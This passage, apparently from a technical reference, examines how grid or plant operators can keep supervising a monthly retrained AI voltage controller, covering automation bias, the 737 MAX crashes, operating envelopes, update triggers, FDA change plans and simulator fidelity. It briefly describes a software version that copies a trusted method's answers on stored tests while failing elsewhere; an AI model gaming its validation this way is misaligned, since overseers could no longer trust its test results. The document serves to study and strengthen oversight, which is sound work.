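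Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds, but the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that both crews in the Indonesian investigation took about eight. It also describes a post-accident simulator test in which the control column became too heavy to move after the pilot did not counter two activations. A delay of a few seconds could therefore make the next step much harder, as it might for a crew taking over from a stalled controller while the voltage falls.

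The rules for modified aircraft contributed to the problem because they require a manufacturer to reassess only the parts of an approved design that a change affects. JATR found that the manufacturer and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover cumulative effects or human factors. JATR members recommended assessing every change against the whole aircraft, including its crew. A utility that assesses each monthly retraining only for voltage accuracy could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale.

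The accidents had several causes, including reliance on a single sensor, so outdated assumptions alone do not explain them. They are also weak evidence that experience with an old version misleads operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed. They therefore had no outdated mental model of it. Instead, the people who designed and approved the aircraft had expectations that proved wrong. With a retrained controller, both problems could occur together if engineers rely on an old crew test and operators expect the old behaviour.

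### Would trained crews do better than volunteers?

There is good reason to expect less harm among professional operators than in the 2019 game. Bansal and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to judge the objects without Marvin or the compute option. Grid operators understand the network, have other instruments and procedures, and can ask a colleague, so they may recognise a bad result even when they did not expect the controller's action.

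However, training does not remove the risk. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. Experts are generally less prone to it than novices, but they still miss failures and follow bad advice. In one study, hospital residents reading heart traces were right 57% of the time, but only 48% when they used software that the researchers had manipulated to give wrong answers. In cockpit simulations, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

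Adding a second person may help less than expected. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation failed to flag. Practice with deliberate automation failures reduces the bias more than a warning that failures are possible, but doesn't eliminate it. None of this research tested updates, but it shows that professionals can rely too much on automation even when they have other evidence available.

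Experience could also make an incompatible update more harmful. The workers in the game had seen only 75 objects when Marvin changed, while a crew might have worked with a controller for years. That experience should help the crew notice a large change in routine operation, but it could also make them slower to abandon an expectation during a rare failure, when they have little time to think.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same sensor fault in the same aircraft. They eventually used the switches that disconnect the stabiliser motor, flew on with manual trim and landed safely. The NTSB found that pilots responded differently on each of the three flights it examined, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. One professional crew's success with an unfamiliar failure is poor evidence that the next crew will cope.

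None of the studies described here tested professional grid, pipeline or nuclear operators before and after a controller was retrained. The 2019 game shows that a more accurate assistant can make its users perform worse, but a utility cannot use the results to estimate how many seconds a crew would lose in a takeover. To measure that delay, researchers could have crews practise with one version on a simulator until their performance levelled off. They could then give some crews an update that only removes old errors and others an equally accurate update that introduces new ones, and compare how quickly each group takes over.

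## Can limits on the controller keep an earlier validation valid?

An owner who cannot test every version of a controller with crews could instead test the limits that all versions must respect. Crews would show that they can supervise any behaviour inside an operating envelope, which is the stated range of conditions, actions and timings within which the controller may act. Engineers could then retrain the controller any number of times, as long as no version could leave the envelope.

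Limits on the controller can keep an earlier validation valid if they are narrow and cover the behaviour that crews rely on. Limiting only the size of the controller's actions is not enough, because a retrained version can stay within those limits and still act at a moment no operator expects.

### Testing an envelope instead of a version

The argument is that if crews can supervise any behaviour the envelope allows, and every later version of the controller stays inside the envelope, then crews can supervise every later version and no new test is needed. The original test must then treat the controller as a variable, like the load or the weather, rather than as a constant, as an ordinary integrated system validation does. It therefore has to sample the range of behaviour the envelope allows.

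In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a position paper on human-AI teams in nuclear process control, Bye (2026) argues that engineers should define the operating envelopes first and then set requirements for the technology according to risk. If a machine-learning controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and conventional backup systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim can then rest on those conventional systems. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly suggested conventional limits on an AI component's inputs and outputs.

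Bye also suggests that AI may not cause kinds of human failure that other automation doesn't, because people's role matters more than how engineers implemented the technology. If so, a crew test should stay valid after retraining that doesn't change the crew's role. But the time a crew has to act is part of its role, and the 10-second version of the invented voltage controller shortened that time. Bye reports no experiments, and the paper's conclusion calls for testing human-AI teams in simulated conditions before they go into service.

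### Ways to hold later versions inside the envelope

The simplest measure is to release only frozen versions. A frozen controller's behaviour does not change between releases, so engineers can examine it, store a copy and restore it later. Bye's case for testing a confined controller relies on this, because it assumes that the same input gives the same output. With online learning, the same voltage sag could lead to a different action a week later. However, freezing does not make each release behave like the previous one.

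Engineers can also put conventional software, often called a filter, between the controller and the equipment. The filter passes on commands within fixed limits and rejects or reduces the others. Retraining does not change the filter, so engineers can verify it once. The filter therefore keeps the same physical limits on what the controller can do after retraining, including how fast its output can change.

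A filter can only block commands, so it cannot help when the controller issues none. Engineers can cover that case by adding a simpler, verified controller that takes over at the boundary of the envelope, known as a Simplex architecture. The backup must take over while it can still recover, so the boundary must lie some way inside the physical limits. The crew benefits because the system responds to a stall in the same way whichever version is running.

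The backup also creates problems. Crews have to know which controller is in charge and how to return control to the learned one, and retraining might change how often the backup steps in. Crews would also very rarely have to take over. If the learned controller stalls once a year and the backup fails on one stall in 100, a crew would have to take over about once a century. A good backup lengthens the time crews spend only monitoring, and Bye asks whether people can still intervene after monitoring for a long time.

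Before giving a new version any control, engineers can run it alongside the old one. The old version stays in control while the new one receives live data and records the commands it would have sent. With five sags a day, a week of this would produce about 35 comparisons, easily enough to show that the new version acts after 10 seconds instead of 60. But this method is much better at revealing a faster version than a slower one. If the new version normally waits 80 seconds, the old one will already have corrected the sag at 60, so engineers would need a simulation to tell whether the new version was slow or had stalled.

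A staged release gives the new version control of one part of the network first. This limits the damage if it performs badly, but for a while operators have to supervise two versions at once and remember which one controls each area. A rollback can restore the old version, perhaps within minutes. Operators who have spent three weeks adjusting to the new version will take longer to readjust, so they need to be told about a rollback just as they would about a release.

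### A limit on the voltage controller's output

Capacitor banks supply reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar). Let *q*(*t*) be the reactive power that the voltage controller has connected in one area at time *t*. A filter could enforce two limits:

0 ≤ *q*(*t*) ≤ 100 Mvar

|*q*(*t*) − *q*(*t*′)| ≤ 40 Mvar whenever *t* and *t*′ are no more than 60 seconds apart

If each bank supplies 20 Mvar, the controller can have at most five banks connected, and the total can change by at most two banks in any minute. Engineers can estimate the effect on the voltage *V* with a common approximation:

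Δ*V* / *V* ≈ Δ*q* / *S*

*S* is the short-circuit capacity, which measures how strongly the grid resists voltage changes at that point. If *S* is 2,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), one bank raises the voltage by about 1% and two banks by about 2%. Even a badly retrained version could therefore change the voltage by only about 2% in a minute.

That is real protection, but the filter would pass the commands of both the 60-second and 10-second versions, since each connects a single bank and so stays within the limits. An operator who expected another 50 seconds would be just as surprised as without the filter, and could still make matters worse. The limits cover only the controller's own switching, so if the controller connects two banks and the operator, unaware of this, connects a third by hand, the voltage rises by about 3%.

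They also don't cover the order of actions, because *q*(*t*) is the same whichever bank the controller connects first. They don't cover explanations either. Suppose the controller displays a reason for each action, and operators use it to decide whether to block the action. A retrained version might give "forecast load increase" where the old one gave "low voltage at the northern substation". The operators could then lose the information they had been using, even if the output were identical.

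### Adding limits on timing and order

To protect the crew's expectations, the owner can work out how much time the crew need and write that into the envelope. Suppose operators need 45 seconds to check for a maintenance team near a bank and block the controller. After a stall, they need 30 seconds to take over, and they have to finish within 90 seconds of the start of the sag. The controller's delay *T*, in seconds, must then satisfy

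45 ≤ *T* ≤ 90 − 30 = 60

The 10-second version falls outside this range, as would much of the 5-to-90-second range in the EU AI Act example. At 5 seconds the crew could not block the controller in time, and at 90 they could not take over in time. The narrow range also means that an operator who remembers the delay from an earlier version can be wrong about the current one by at most 15 seconds.

A timer in the filter can enforce the minimum by rejecting any command in the first 45 seconds of a sag. It should discard these commands, not store them, because the sag may have cleared by the time a stored command goes through. Enforcing the maximum requires the backup, which connects a bank if the voltage is still low after 60 seconds. If nothing has switched shortly after that, both controllers have failed and the crew should take over.

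The owner can fix the order of actions with a list of banks for each area and post the lists in the control room. An operator then knows which bank comes next and can check whether anyone is working near it.

These limits reduce performance somewhat. Suppose that of 150 sags a month, 90 last until something switches and 60 clear on their own within 10 to 45 seconds. Making the 10-second version wait 45 seconds adds 35 seconds of low voltage to each of the 90, or about 53 minutes a month, and up to 35 seconds to each of the others. It also avoids 60 unnecessary connections and the wear they cause. Requiring banks to connect in a fixed order can also increase switching. If the best-placed bank would raise the voltage at the weak point by 1% and the first two on the list by only 0.6% each, correcting a 0.9% shortfall takes two banks instead of one.

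Retraining can still improve decisions that the crew do not need to predict closely, such as how many banks to connect and when to disconnect them. But each further limit leaves the controller less to learn. With enough limits, a conventional controller would do the job nearly as well and would be easier to test.

The envelope also protects only behaviour that somebody thought to include. The engineers who left the 60-second delay out of the specification would have left it out of an envelope too.

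### Testing crews at the edges

Crews who do well with the controller's typical behaviour have not shown that they can handle everything the envelope permits. If the controller usually waits 55 seconds before acting, a test at 55 seconds is weak evidence that crews can block it when it waits only 45. The hardest delay also depends on the task, since a short delay makes blocking harder and a long one makes recovery from a stall harder.

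| Behaviour | Limit | Hard case for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| First switching action | 45 to 60 seconds after the sag begins | A maintenance team is near the bank and the controller acts at 45 seconds |
| Order of banks | Posted list for each area | The first bank is out of service, so the second connects |
| Change in output | At most 40 Mvar in a minute | Two banks connect close together while an operator is about to connect another |
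| Response to a stall | Backup acts at 60 seconds | The backup also fails during a burst of other alarms |

These cases can occur together. An envelope with upper and lower limits on four quantities has 2⁴ = 16 corners. The owner does not have to test all of them, but must explain why the untested ones are easier than those the crews tried.

The worst case for operators may lie in the middle of the range rather than at a corner. An operator who gives a sag 50 seconds to clear before connecting a bank by hand may do so just as a controller with a 50-second delay connects another. A delay of 45 or 60 seconds would not produce quite the same overlap. The scenarios should therefore include mid-range delays close to the times when operators tend to act.

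The test must also include a change of version. Crews could do well with a 60-second controller after a month's practice, and equally well with a 45-second one after another month, yet struggle on the first day after the switch. The owner could check for this by switching practised crews from one extreme of the envelope to the other without warning. If the crews still block and take over in time, this supports the claim that later versions inside the envelope need no new crew test.

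### How aviation authorities treat learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (August 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. A controller retrained offline every month counts as learned AI, and one that learns online counts as learning AI.

For learned AI, the designer may train an update on data collected in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a company can release updates. It does not accept that a new version can simply inherit an old one's approval, but it does call for "sufficient and proportional" methods for assuring revisions. Under such a method, an envelope might justify a lighter assessment, in which engineers check that the new version stays inside the limits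 instead of repeating every test.

Nobody can qualify every version of an AI that keeps learning, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. In its roadmap, the FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as rules on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap sets out a strategy and does not change the regulations.

The FAA would treat most problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors issues, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not. An autopilot whose timing changed every month would seem to pose such a risk. The agency also stresses that pilots need a solid understanding of how automation works and how it malfunctions, which is hard to maintain if the malfunctions change with each version.

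The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach more on the conditions in which a system may operate. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain", along with configuration control and monitoring after deployment. The paper doesn't include the FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems, but configuration control is much easier to apply to numbered, frozen versions than to a controller that changes after every observation. EASA also wants authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

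An operational domain might state the loads, network layouts and weather in which the voltage controller may run, but both the 60-second and 10-second versions could operate within it. To protect the crew, the owner would also have to limit what the controller does in those conditions.

EASA is still developing its rules and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft concept paper extending its guidance to reinforcement learning. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes "shadow operations" in which a system gathers real-world data, much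 like the parallel running described above. In the draft, EASA also considers having an independent system take over some of the human oversight of highly automated systems. These ideas resemble parts of the envelope approach, but the concept paper is not binding.

### When the grid outgrows the envelope

A frozen controller can't adapt to drift, and a tightly bounded one may be unable to use what it learns from retraining. If a voltage controller degraded over time as the district heating forecasts did, limits that barely affected its performance at first could later reduce it substantially.

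The limits can become outdated too. The 40 Mvar limit kept voltage changes to about 2% because the short-circuit capacity was 2,000 MVA. If a line outage halves that capacity, switching the same two banks changes the voltage by about 4%. If a new line doubles the original capacity, switching them changes the voltage by only 1%, which may be too little to correct a sag in time.

Engineers could limit the estimated voltage change instead of the number of megavars, so that Δ*q* / *S* stays at or below 2%. The filter would then adapt to the grid, provided it had an up-to-date value of *S*. But a limit that keeps the electrical effect constant can change what the operators see. With a capacity of 4,000 MVA, the filter would allow 80 Mvar in a minute, and crews who had only ever seen two banks connect in that time might see four.

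Engineers can use the filter's records to help judge when the envelope no longer suits the grid. If the filter rejected 2% of the controller's commands in the first month and 30% two years later, retraining is probably pushing the controller towards actions that the envelope forbids. The controller may have learned something useful about the grid, or its training may have gone wrong, so engineers would have to investigate before changing the limits.

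If the envelope is widened, the earlier crew test does not cover the added range, so crews have to try the new limits first. The old limits can stay in force until the crews pass, though voltage control will be poorer for some months. With this approach, the owner might need crew tests every year or two, or after a major change to the network, instead of every month.

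## Which updates should trigger a new test with crews?

An operating envelope can spare crews a new test only while the controller stays within the limits someone thought to set. For other updates, the owner needs a re-validation trigger, a condition that requires it to test the controller with crews again. The owner should set this condition before seeing the new version, because engineers who have just improved a controller will want to release it.

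The owner should base triggers on measured differences in behaviour between the new version and the reference version, on events in operation, and on elapsed time. The first kind is the most useful because it can stop a release before any crew works with it on shift. The owner also needs the other two because engineers can only measure differences they have thought to look for.

### Four kinds of trigger

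An owner can list types of change that always require a crew test, such as a vendor replacing the model, a new kind of input, or an action the controller could not take before. NUREG-0711 uses a variant of this approach, with conditions based on a change's likely effect on the crew's work. A list is easy to apply and can be used before release, but it works badly for routine retraining. If the list omits retraining, the 10-second version of the invented voltage controller goes into service without a crew test, but if the list includes it, the utility has to test crews every month. A list can also require unnecessary tests, since a vendor's new model may behave almost exactly like the old one.

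A trigger based on measured behaviour would catch the 10-second version, whatever the engineers called the update. It would miss changes in anything they did not measure and in situations they did not simulate.

Events in operation, such as overrides, late takeovers and near misses, can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, including ones that come from the crew or the grid rather than the update. But the utility learns of these events only after the new version is in service, and it learns of near misses only if people report them.

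Suppose crews override the reference version three times a month on average, and the utility investigates whenever it counts eight or more overrides in a month. If overrides occur independently, random variation alone would trigger an investigation in about 1.2% of months, or roughly once every seven years. If a new version triples the average to nine a month, the count has about a 68% chance of reaching eight in the first month, and by then the next version is due. A fall in overrides could also be a bad sign, because crews may have stopped checking the controller.

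The simplest trigger is elapsed time or the number of updates since the last crew test. It catches slow change, staff turnover and fading skills, and it does not depend on anyone measuring the right thing. It catches sudden changes poorly. If a utility tests its crews every January and an update in February shortens the delay, the crews work with the shorter delay for 11 months before the next test. Counting updates also fails for online learning, which has no separate releases to count.

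### Measuring the difference between two versions

To measure how much a controller's behaviour has changed, engineers run the new version and a stored copy of the reference version through the same simulated scenarios. Each pair of runs starts from the same grid state, with the same loads and equipment failures. Engineers use a simulation rather than a recording because the grid has to respond to each version's actions.

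Suppose the engineers simulate 180 voltage sags, of which 72 would clear by themselves within 10 to 45 seconds. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Reference version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average voltage error | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Median delay before the first switching action | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Switched although the sag would have cleared by itself | 0 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
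| Connected the same first bank as the reference version in lasting sags | – | 43 of 108 |

The engineers in the original example looked only at the first row. The other three rows show that the controller acts sooner, acts more often and usually starts with an unfamiliar bank.

Averages can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose another version keeps the 60-second delay in 171 scenarios but waits 160 seconds in the remaining nine. The average delay rises by only 5 seconds, but in those nine scenarios a crew would probably conclude that the controller had stalled. Engineers should calculate the difference for each scenario and report the largest ones.

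Some differences will be noise. If the simulation varies load at random, even the reference version won't behave identically in two runs. Engineers can compare several runs of that version to see how much its delay varies, and disregard differences of that size.

The replay can also become too easy to pass. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a new version of data-analysis software copies a trusted method's answers on every stored test and gives wrong answers everywhere else. A controller could drift towards this if engineers repeatedly adjusted it to match the reference version on the same 180 sags. They can avoid this by generating new scenarios for each release and running both the new version and the reference version on them.

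Engineers should compare each update with the reference version to judge whether the old crew test still applies, and with the previous version to judge whether the update will surprise the crews. Ten updates that each shorten the delay by 5 seconds take it from 60 seconds to 10, although no single step looks large. The previous version also matters because it is the one the crews have been working with. If the delay drifted down to 45 seconds over a year and an update then restored it to 60, the difference from the reference version would be zero, yet the crews would have to readjust by 15 seconds.

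### Why a threshold needs crew data

A replay can measure a 50-second change in the delay, but finding out how many seconds a crew can tolerate requires watching crews work with controllers whose timing has changed.

Suppose researchers let crews practise with the 60-second version, then shorten the delay without warning and stage a stall. In these invented results, the crews take over in time in 95% of scenarios when the delay is unchanged, 93% when it is 15 seconds shorter, 84% when it is 30 seconds shorter and 70% when it is 50 seconds shorter. If the owner requires at least 90%, linear interpolation between the second and third results puts the threshold at a 20-second reduction. If the owner requires 94%, the threshold is a reduction of about 7.5 seconds.

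Without such results, a threshold of 20 seconds is no easier to defend than one of 5 or 40. The right threshold may also differ between blocking and takeovers. Telling crews about the change in advance might raise it considerably or hardly at all.

An owner without crew data can set a provisional threshold by estimating how long each task takes, though those estimates are also claims about people and may be wrong. The owner could collect better data during the original validation by including a few scenarios with deliberately altered versions of the controller. Published studies don't yet provide the data needed for grid crews.

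### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving updates in advance. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a predetermined change plan in their application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers devices that use AI. According to the National Law Review, the agency issued a final text on 18 August 2025. That text appears to be the latest edition and has the same main components as the 2024 version. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it must satisfy the law another way.

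A plan has three parts: a description of each planned modification, the methods for developing, testing and releasing new versions, including the pass marks, and an assessment of each modification's benefits and risks, alone and in combination. If a version fails a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must not release that version. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan will probably need a new application, and the device generally becomes illegal to sell in the meantime.

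Two of FDA's recommendations would suit a retrained controller. FDA advises comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which catches gradual drift as well as sudden changes. It also advises manufacturers to keep the planned modifications few and specific. A plan that allows almost any behaviour gives no protection, and the same is true under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act.

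FDA's guidance is weaker on the people who use the device, and it leaves manufacturers to work out when a user test is necessary. It asks them to consider whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to interact with the new version, and to plan how they will inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The triggers it mentions, such as a certain quantity of new data, observed drift or a fixed interval, are only for retraining or evaluating the software.

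One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is worryingly similar to the 10-second controller. An imaging system highlights possible cancers in real time, and its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, so the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The example doesn't mention a test with doctors. Slightly faster highlighting may well be harmless, and a real plan would contain more detail, but a voltage controller whose plan covered only speed and accuracy could be updated in the same way, without a test with crews.

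The system is also less tested for software that updates itself. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had authorised change plans but no AI device that adapts in use.

### When a modified medical device needs testing with users

The FDA has separate criteria for the human-factors evidence it expects in an application. It finalized these on 29 May 2026, replacing a 2022 draft. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that manufacturers had not always known which devices needed human-factors testing. The agency also reissued its general human-factors guidance in August 2026.

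A manufacturer that modifies a device considers whether the change affects the user interface, the intended users and uses, the environment of use, the training or the labelling. If the change affects none of these, the manufacturer has little to submit. Otherwise, the manufacturer examines the critical tasks, those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. If the change adds critical tasks or affects existing ones, the manufacturer may have to submit the results of a new test with users.

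Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that the final FDA guidance adds another decision point, with further risk-based factors. The guidance appears to allow a smaller submission when a modification affects critical tasks but the existing protections against error still work.

Taking over from a stalled voltage controller would surely be a critical task. But the owner might never consider it, because the 10-second version leaves the screens, users and instructions unchanged. If the owner noticed the new delay and wrote it into the instructions, that would change the labelling, and the owner would have to go on to the critical tasks. If it missed the delay, it could stop at the earlier question. The criteria would therefore work much better if the owner applied them after a replay of both versions rather than before.

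### How small losses add up

An update that makes the crew's performance slightly worse may be acceptable if it brings other benefits, but these losses could add up if the owner accepts one every month.

Suppose crews using the reference version take over in time in 95% of scenarios, and the rule allows each monthly update to be up to 1 percentage point worse than its predecessor. After *n* accepted updates, the rule permits performance as low as 95 − *n* percent. After 12 updates, crews could be taking over in time in only 83% of scenarios, although every update passed. If the owner compares every update with the reference version instead, the lowest performance permitted stays at 94%.

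Some updates will help the crews, and most may make no difference, so these floors are not forecasts. But only the comparison with the reference version prevents the worst case.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when developers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that classifies patients. They judged the software by sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse on either measure, as long as it was better on at least one.

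In one simulation, each update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points, with the measure that worsened alternating between updates. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. If all of them passed, 12 updates would lower both by 7.5 points, more than the 5-point margin. The rule that compared each update with the last approved version consistently allowed this kind of decline. Requiring an improvement on one measure did not prevent it.

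Comparing updates only with the original version can instead allow later gains to be lost. Suppose one update raises timely takeovers from 95% to 98%. The next could lower them to 94% and still be within 1 point of the original. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, in which the proposed updates alternately improved and deteriorated, this rule did little better than approving every update.

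The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version. This would slow the loss, since performance could fall from 98% by only 1 point per update, but it could still end at 94%. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. With a 1-point margin, no update could then fall below 97% once the 98% version was approved.

Their error guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) repeats this warning about such methods. A grid does change, so the old 95% may no longer hold even for the reference version. If a new transmission line has made takeovers harder, the owner should retest the reference version under the new conditions before blaming an update. Feng and colleagues also judged software only by its accuracy, so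 their simulations of approval rules don't show how users respond to updates.

### The chance of a wrong pass

Tests can also go wrong by chance. If an update is unacceptable but has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the owner might reasonably take that risk once. If it faces 12 such updates in a year and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹² = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

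This assumes that all 12 updates are unacceptable and that the tests are independent. If only two updates are unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes falls to about 10%. The tests may not be independent. If the owner uses the same scenarios every month, a weakness in those scenarios could let every bad update through. In the extreme case where all 12 pass or fail together, the chance is 5%, but a wrong pass would release all 12 bad updates.

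The number of attempts matters more than the number of months. Engineers can adjust a version that fails in the morning and try again that afternoon, so they could make 12 attempts before a single release. An owner should count every attempt, including the failed ones.

The owner can reduce the overall risk by making each test stricter. If each of 12 independent tests has a 0.43% chance of a wrong pass, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 5%. But a stricter test needs more data, which costs much more to collect when crews run the scenarios than when a computer does.

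### Proposals from 2026

Sun and colleagues designed continual validation to keep this risk under control however many updates there are. It was developed for "AI analysts", software agents that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. The method is meant to limit false positives, such as claims that two products are equivalent when they are not.

For each update, the validator freezes the new version and simulates new data in which a positive answer would be wrong. It runs the new version and a trusted reference method on the same data, then calculates an upper limit on the new version's false-positive rate. The update goes into use only if this limit is low enough in every scenario. Each successive update gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget:

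*δ*<sub>r</sub> = 6*δ* / (π²*r*²)

Here *δ* is the allowed chance of ever releasing an unacceptable version, and *δ*<sub>r</sub> is the share for update number *r*. This leaves out the part of the budget that Sun and colleagues reserve for uncertainty about the reference method. The shares never add up to more than *δ*, even if the updates continue forever. If *δ* is 5%, the first update gets about 3.0% and the 12th gets 0.02%.

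In two examples, an AI model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. Continual validation held them to at most 4.5% and 4.4%. It also kept 82% and 96% of the best valid updates' ability to detect real effects, so it did not limit false positives just by rejecting every update.

The guarantee is mathematical, but it holds only for situations the simulated scenarios cover. The validator also needs a frozen version to test, a trustworthy reference method and a supply of new data. One example uses data from volunteers in an earlier drug study, but the validation is entirely simulated and does not test how people work with successive versions.

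A utility could use continual validation to limit the chance of ever releasing a controller that goes outside its operating envelope too often in simulation. The method would be harder to use for tests of crews taking over from the controller. The utility cannot generate thousands of fresh crews, and crews learn from each test, so their later results are not independent of the earlier ones. The allowed chance of error also shrinks over time, so each update would need more crew data than the last, while fewer untested crews remained.

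*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5. The highest is for systems that remain trustworthy while their owners change them in a controlled way. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning research, not for certification. The survey states that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change", but an owner would still have to decide which changes are material. It also warns that people offer limited protection if they lack the information, time or authority to intervene, though it presents no new tests with operators.

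### A trigger table for the voltage controller

The table below gives an example for a voltage controller without the timing limits of an operating envelope. All its numbers were invented for this reference, and no regulator or utility has adopted them. The 20-second threshold comes from the invented crew results above.

| Kind of trigger | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | The vendor replaces the model, or engineers add an input or a new kind of action | Test crews on all affected tasks before release |
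| Difference from the reference version | The delay differs by more than 20 seconds in any takeover or blocking scenario, or the first bank differs in more than 10% of scenarios | Test crews on takeovers and blocking before release |
| Difference from the previous version | The delay differs by more than 10 seconds in any scenario | Brief every crew before release |
| Events in operation | Eight or more overrides in a month, or any takeover more than 90 seconds after a sag begins | Investigate at once, restore the previous version if necessary, and test crews if their expectations contributed |
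| Time or number of updates | 12 months or 12 releases since the last crew test | Test crews on takeovers and blocking, even if no other condition applies |

Suppose the utility tests its crews with the 60-second version in January. The releases from February to May wait 58, 55, 52 and 50 seconds and use the same banks, so none of them requires a briefing or a test. In June, retraining shortens the delay to 38 seconds. This is 12 seconds less than in May, so the crews need a briefing, and 22 seconds less than in January, so they also need a test. Comparing June only with May would have led to a briefing but no test.

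If the crews pass, the June version becomes the new reference version, but the pass mark must stay the same. If the utility required 90% timely takeovers in January, it should require 90% in June too, not just a result close to January's. Otherwise, bio-creep could return through the crew tests themselves.

In July, retraining produces the 10-second version. Its delay is 28 seconds shorter than June's, so the utility has to test it with crews before releasing it. If the retraining had changed only the reasons the controller displays for its actions, none of the conditions for a test before release would have applied. The utility would then have learned of any problem only through a rise in overrides, a late takeover or the next yearly test.

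## How can the training simulator keep up with the controller?

A crew test of the 10-second controller is useful only if the simulator runs that version. If it still runs the 60-second version, the crews will repeat their earlier test.

A training simulator can keep up with monthly retraining if engineers install each new version of the controller there before releasing it to the control room. Copying the software is easier than making sure that the copy receives the same inputs and that the simulated grid responds like the real one. US nuclear plants must keep their simulators accurate, but the industry's published update periods are far longer than a month. Grid and pipeline companies have no comparable duty.

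### What crews learn from an outdated simulator

An outdated simulator does the most harm in rare events, because crews get nearly all their experience of those events on the simulator. Suppose the voltage controller stalls once a year and each of the six crews practises ten stalls a year on the simulator. A crew would meet a real stall about once every six years, after about 60 simulated ones. If the simulator ran the 60-second version throughout, those exercises would have taught the crew to wait 60 seconds. Nuclear regulators call training that makes people do worse on the real equipment "negative training".

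Crews would soon learn from everyday work that the controller now acts after 10 seconds, but they would have practised takeovers only with the older timing.

### The nuclear rule on simulator fidelity

The NRC's rule on simulators, 10 CFR 55.46 (eCFR, *Simulation facilities*), requires a simulator modelled on a particular plant to "demonstrate expected plant response" to operators' actions and to the normal and accident conditions it was designed to cover. Throughout the simulator's life, the plant has to test its performance against the plant's actual or predicted performance and correct any discrepancies.

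Under one NRC provision, trainees may gain some of their required experience on a simulator instead of at the plant's own controls, but only if its reactor model replicates the most recent core load, the fuel now in the reactor. The eCFR text of Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, has a similar requirement. The NRC thus already recognises that the fuel changes on a schedule and that the simulator has to match it. A rule for learned controllers could similarly require the simulator to run the most recent release.

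The NRC's simulator rule relies heavily on plants to find their own errors. When the agency adopted the rule (NRC, 2001), it stopped requiring plants to certify their simulators and to send in routine reports of uncorrected test failures. Plants now keep their test results and make records of any uncorrected failures available to inspectors.

The rule sets no deadline in months, but plants can turn to an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, for one. The current edition is ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), reaffirmed in 2024. According to the American Nuclear Society's clarification of the 2009 edition, a plant has 30 months for the first upgrade after the simulator is built, apparently counted from the start of commercial operation. It has 12 months to review each later update of the simulator's design data and decide whether the simulator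 needs changing. The 2018 edition may set different periods.

With monthly retraining, 12 new versions of the controller could enter service before the plant had decided whether to update the simulator, and 30 before a first upgrade. The work itself may take even longer. A plant that took a year to decide and six more months to install a version would have 18 newer ones by the time it finished. These periods are upper limits, and a plant may act sooner.

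On a strict reading, the regulation demands more than the standard. If the plant's controller now acts after 10 seconds but the simulator's version still acts after 60, the simulator no longer demonstrates the expected response, even if the change was recent. But a regulator would first have to discover the difference, and at one US plant the regulator discovered such a difference only after an emergency shutdown.

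### The River Bend shutdown

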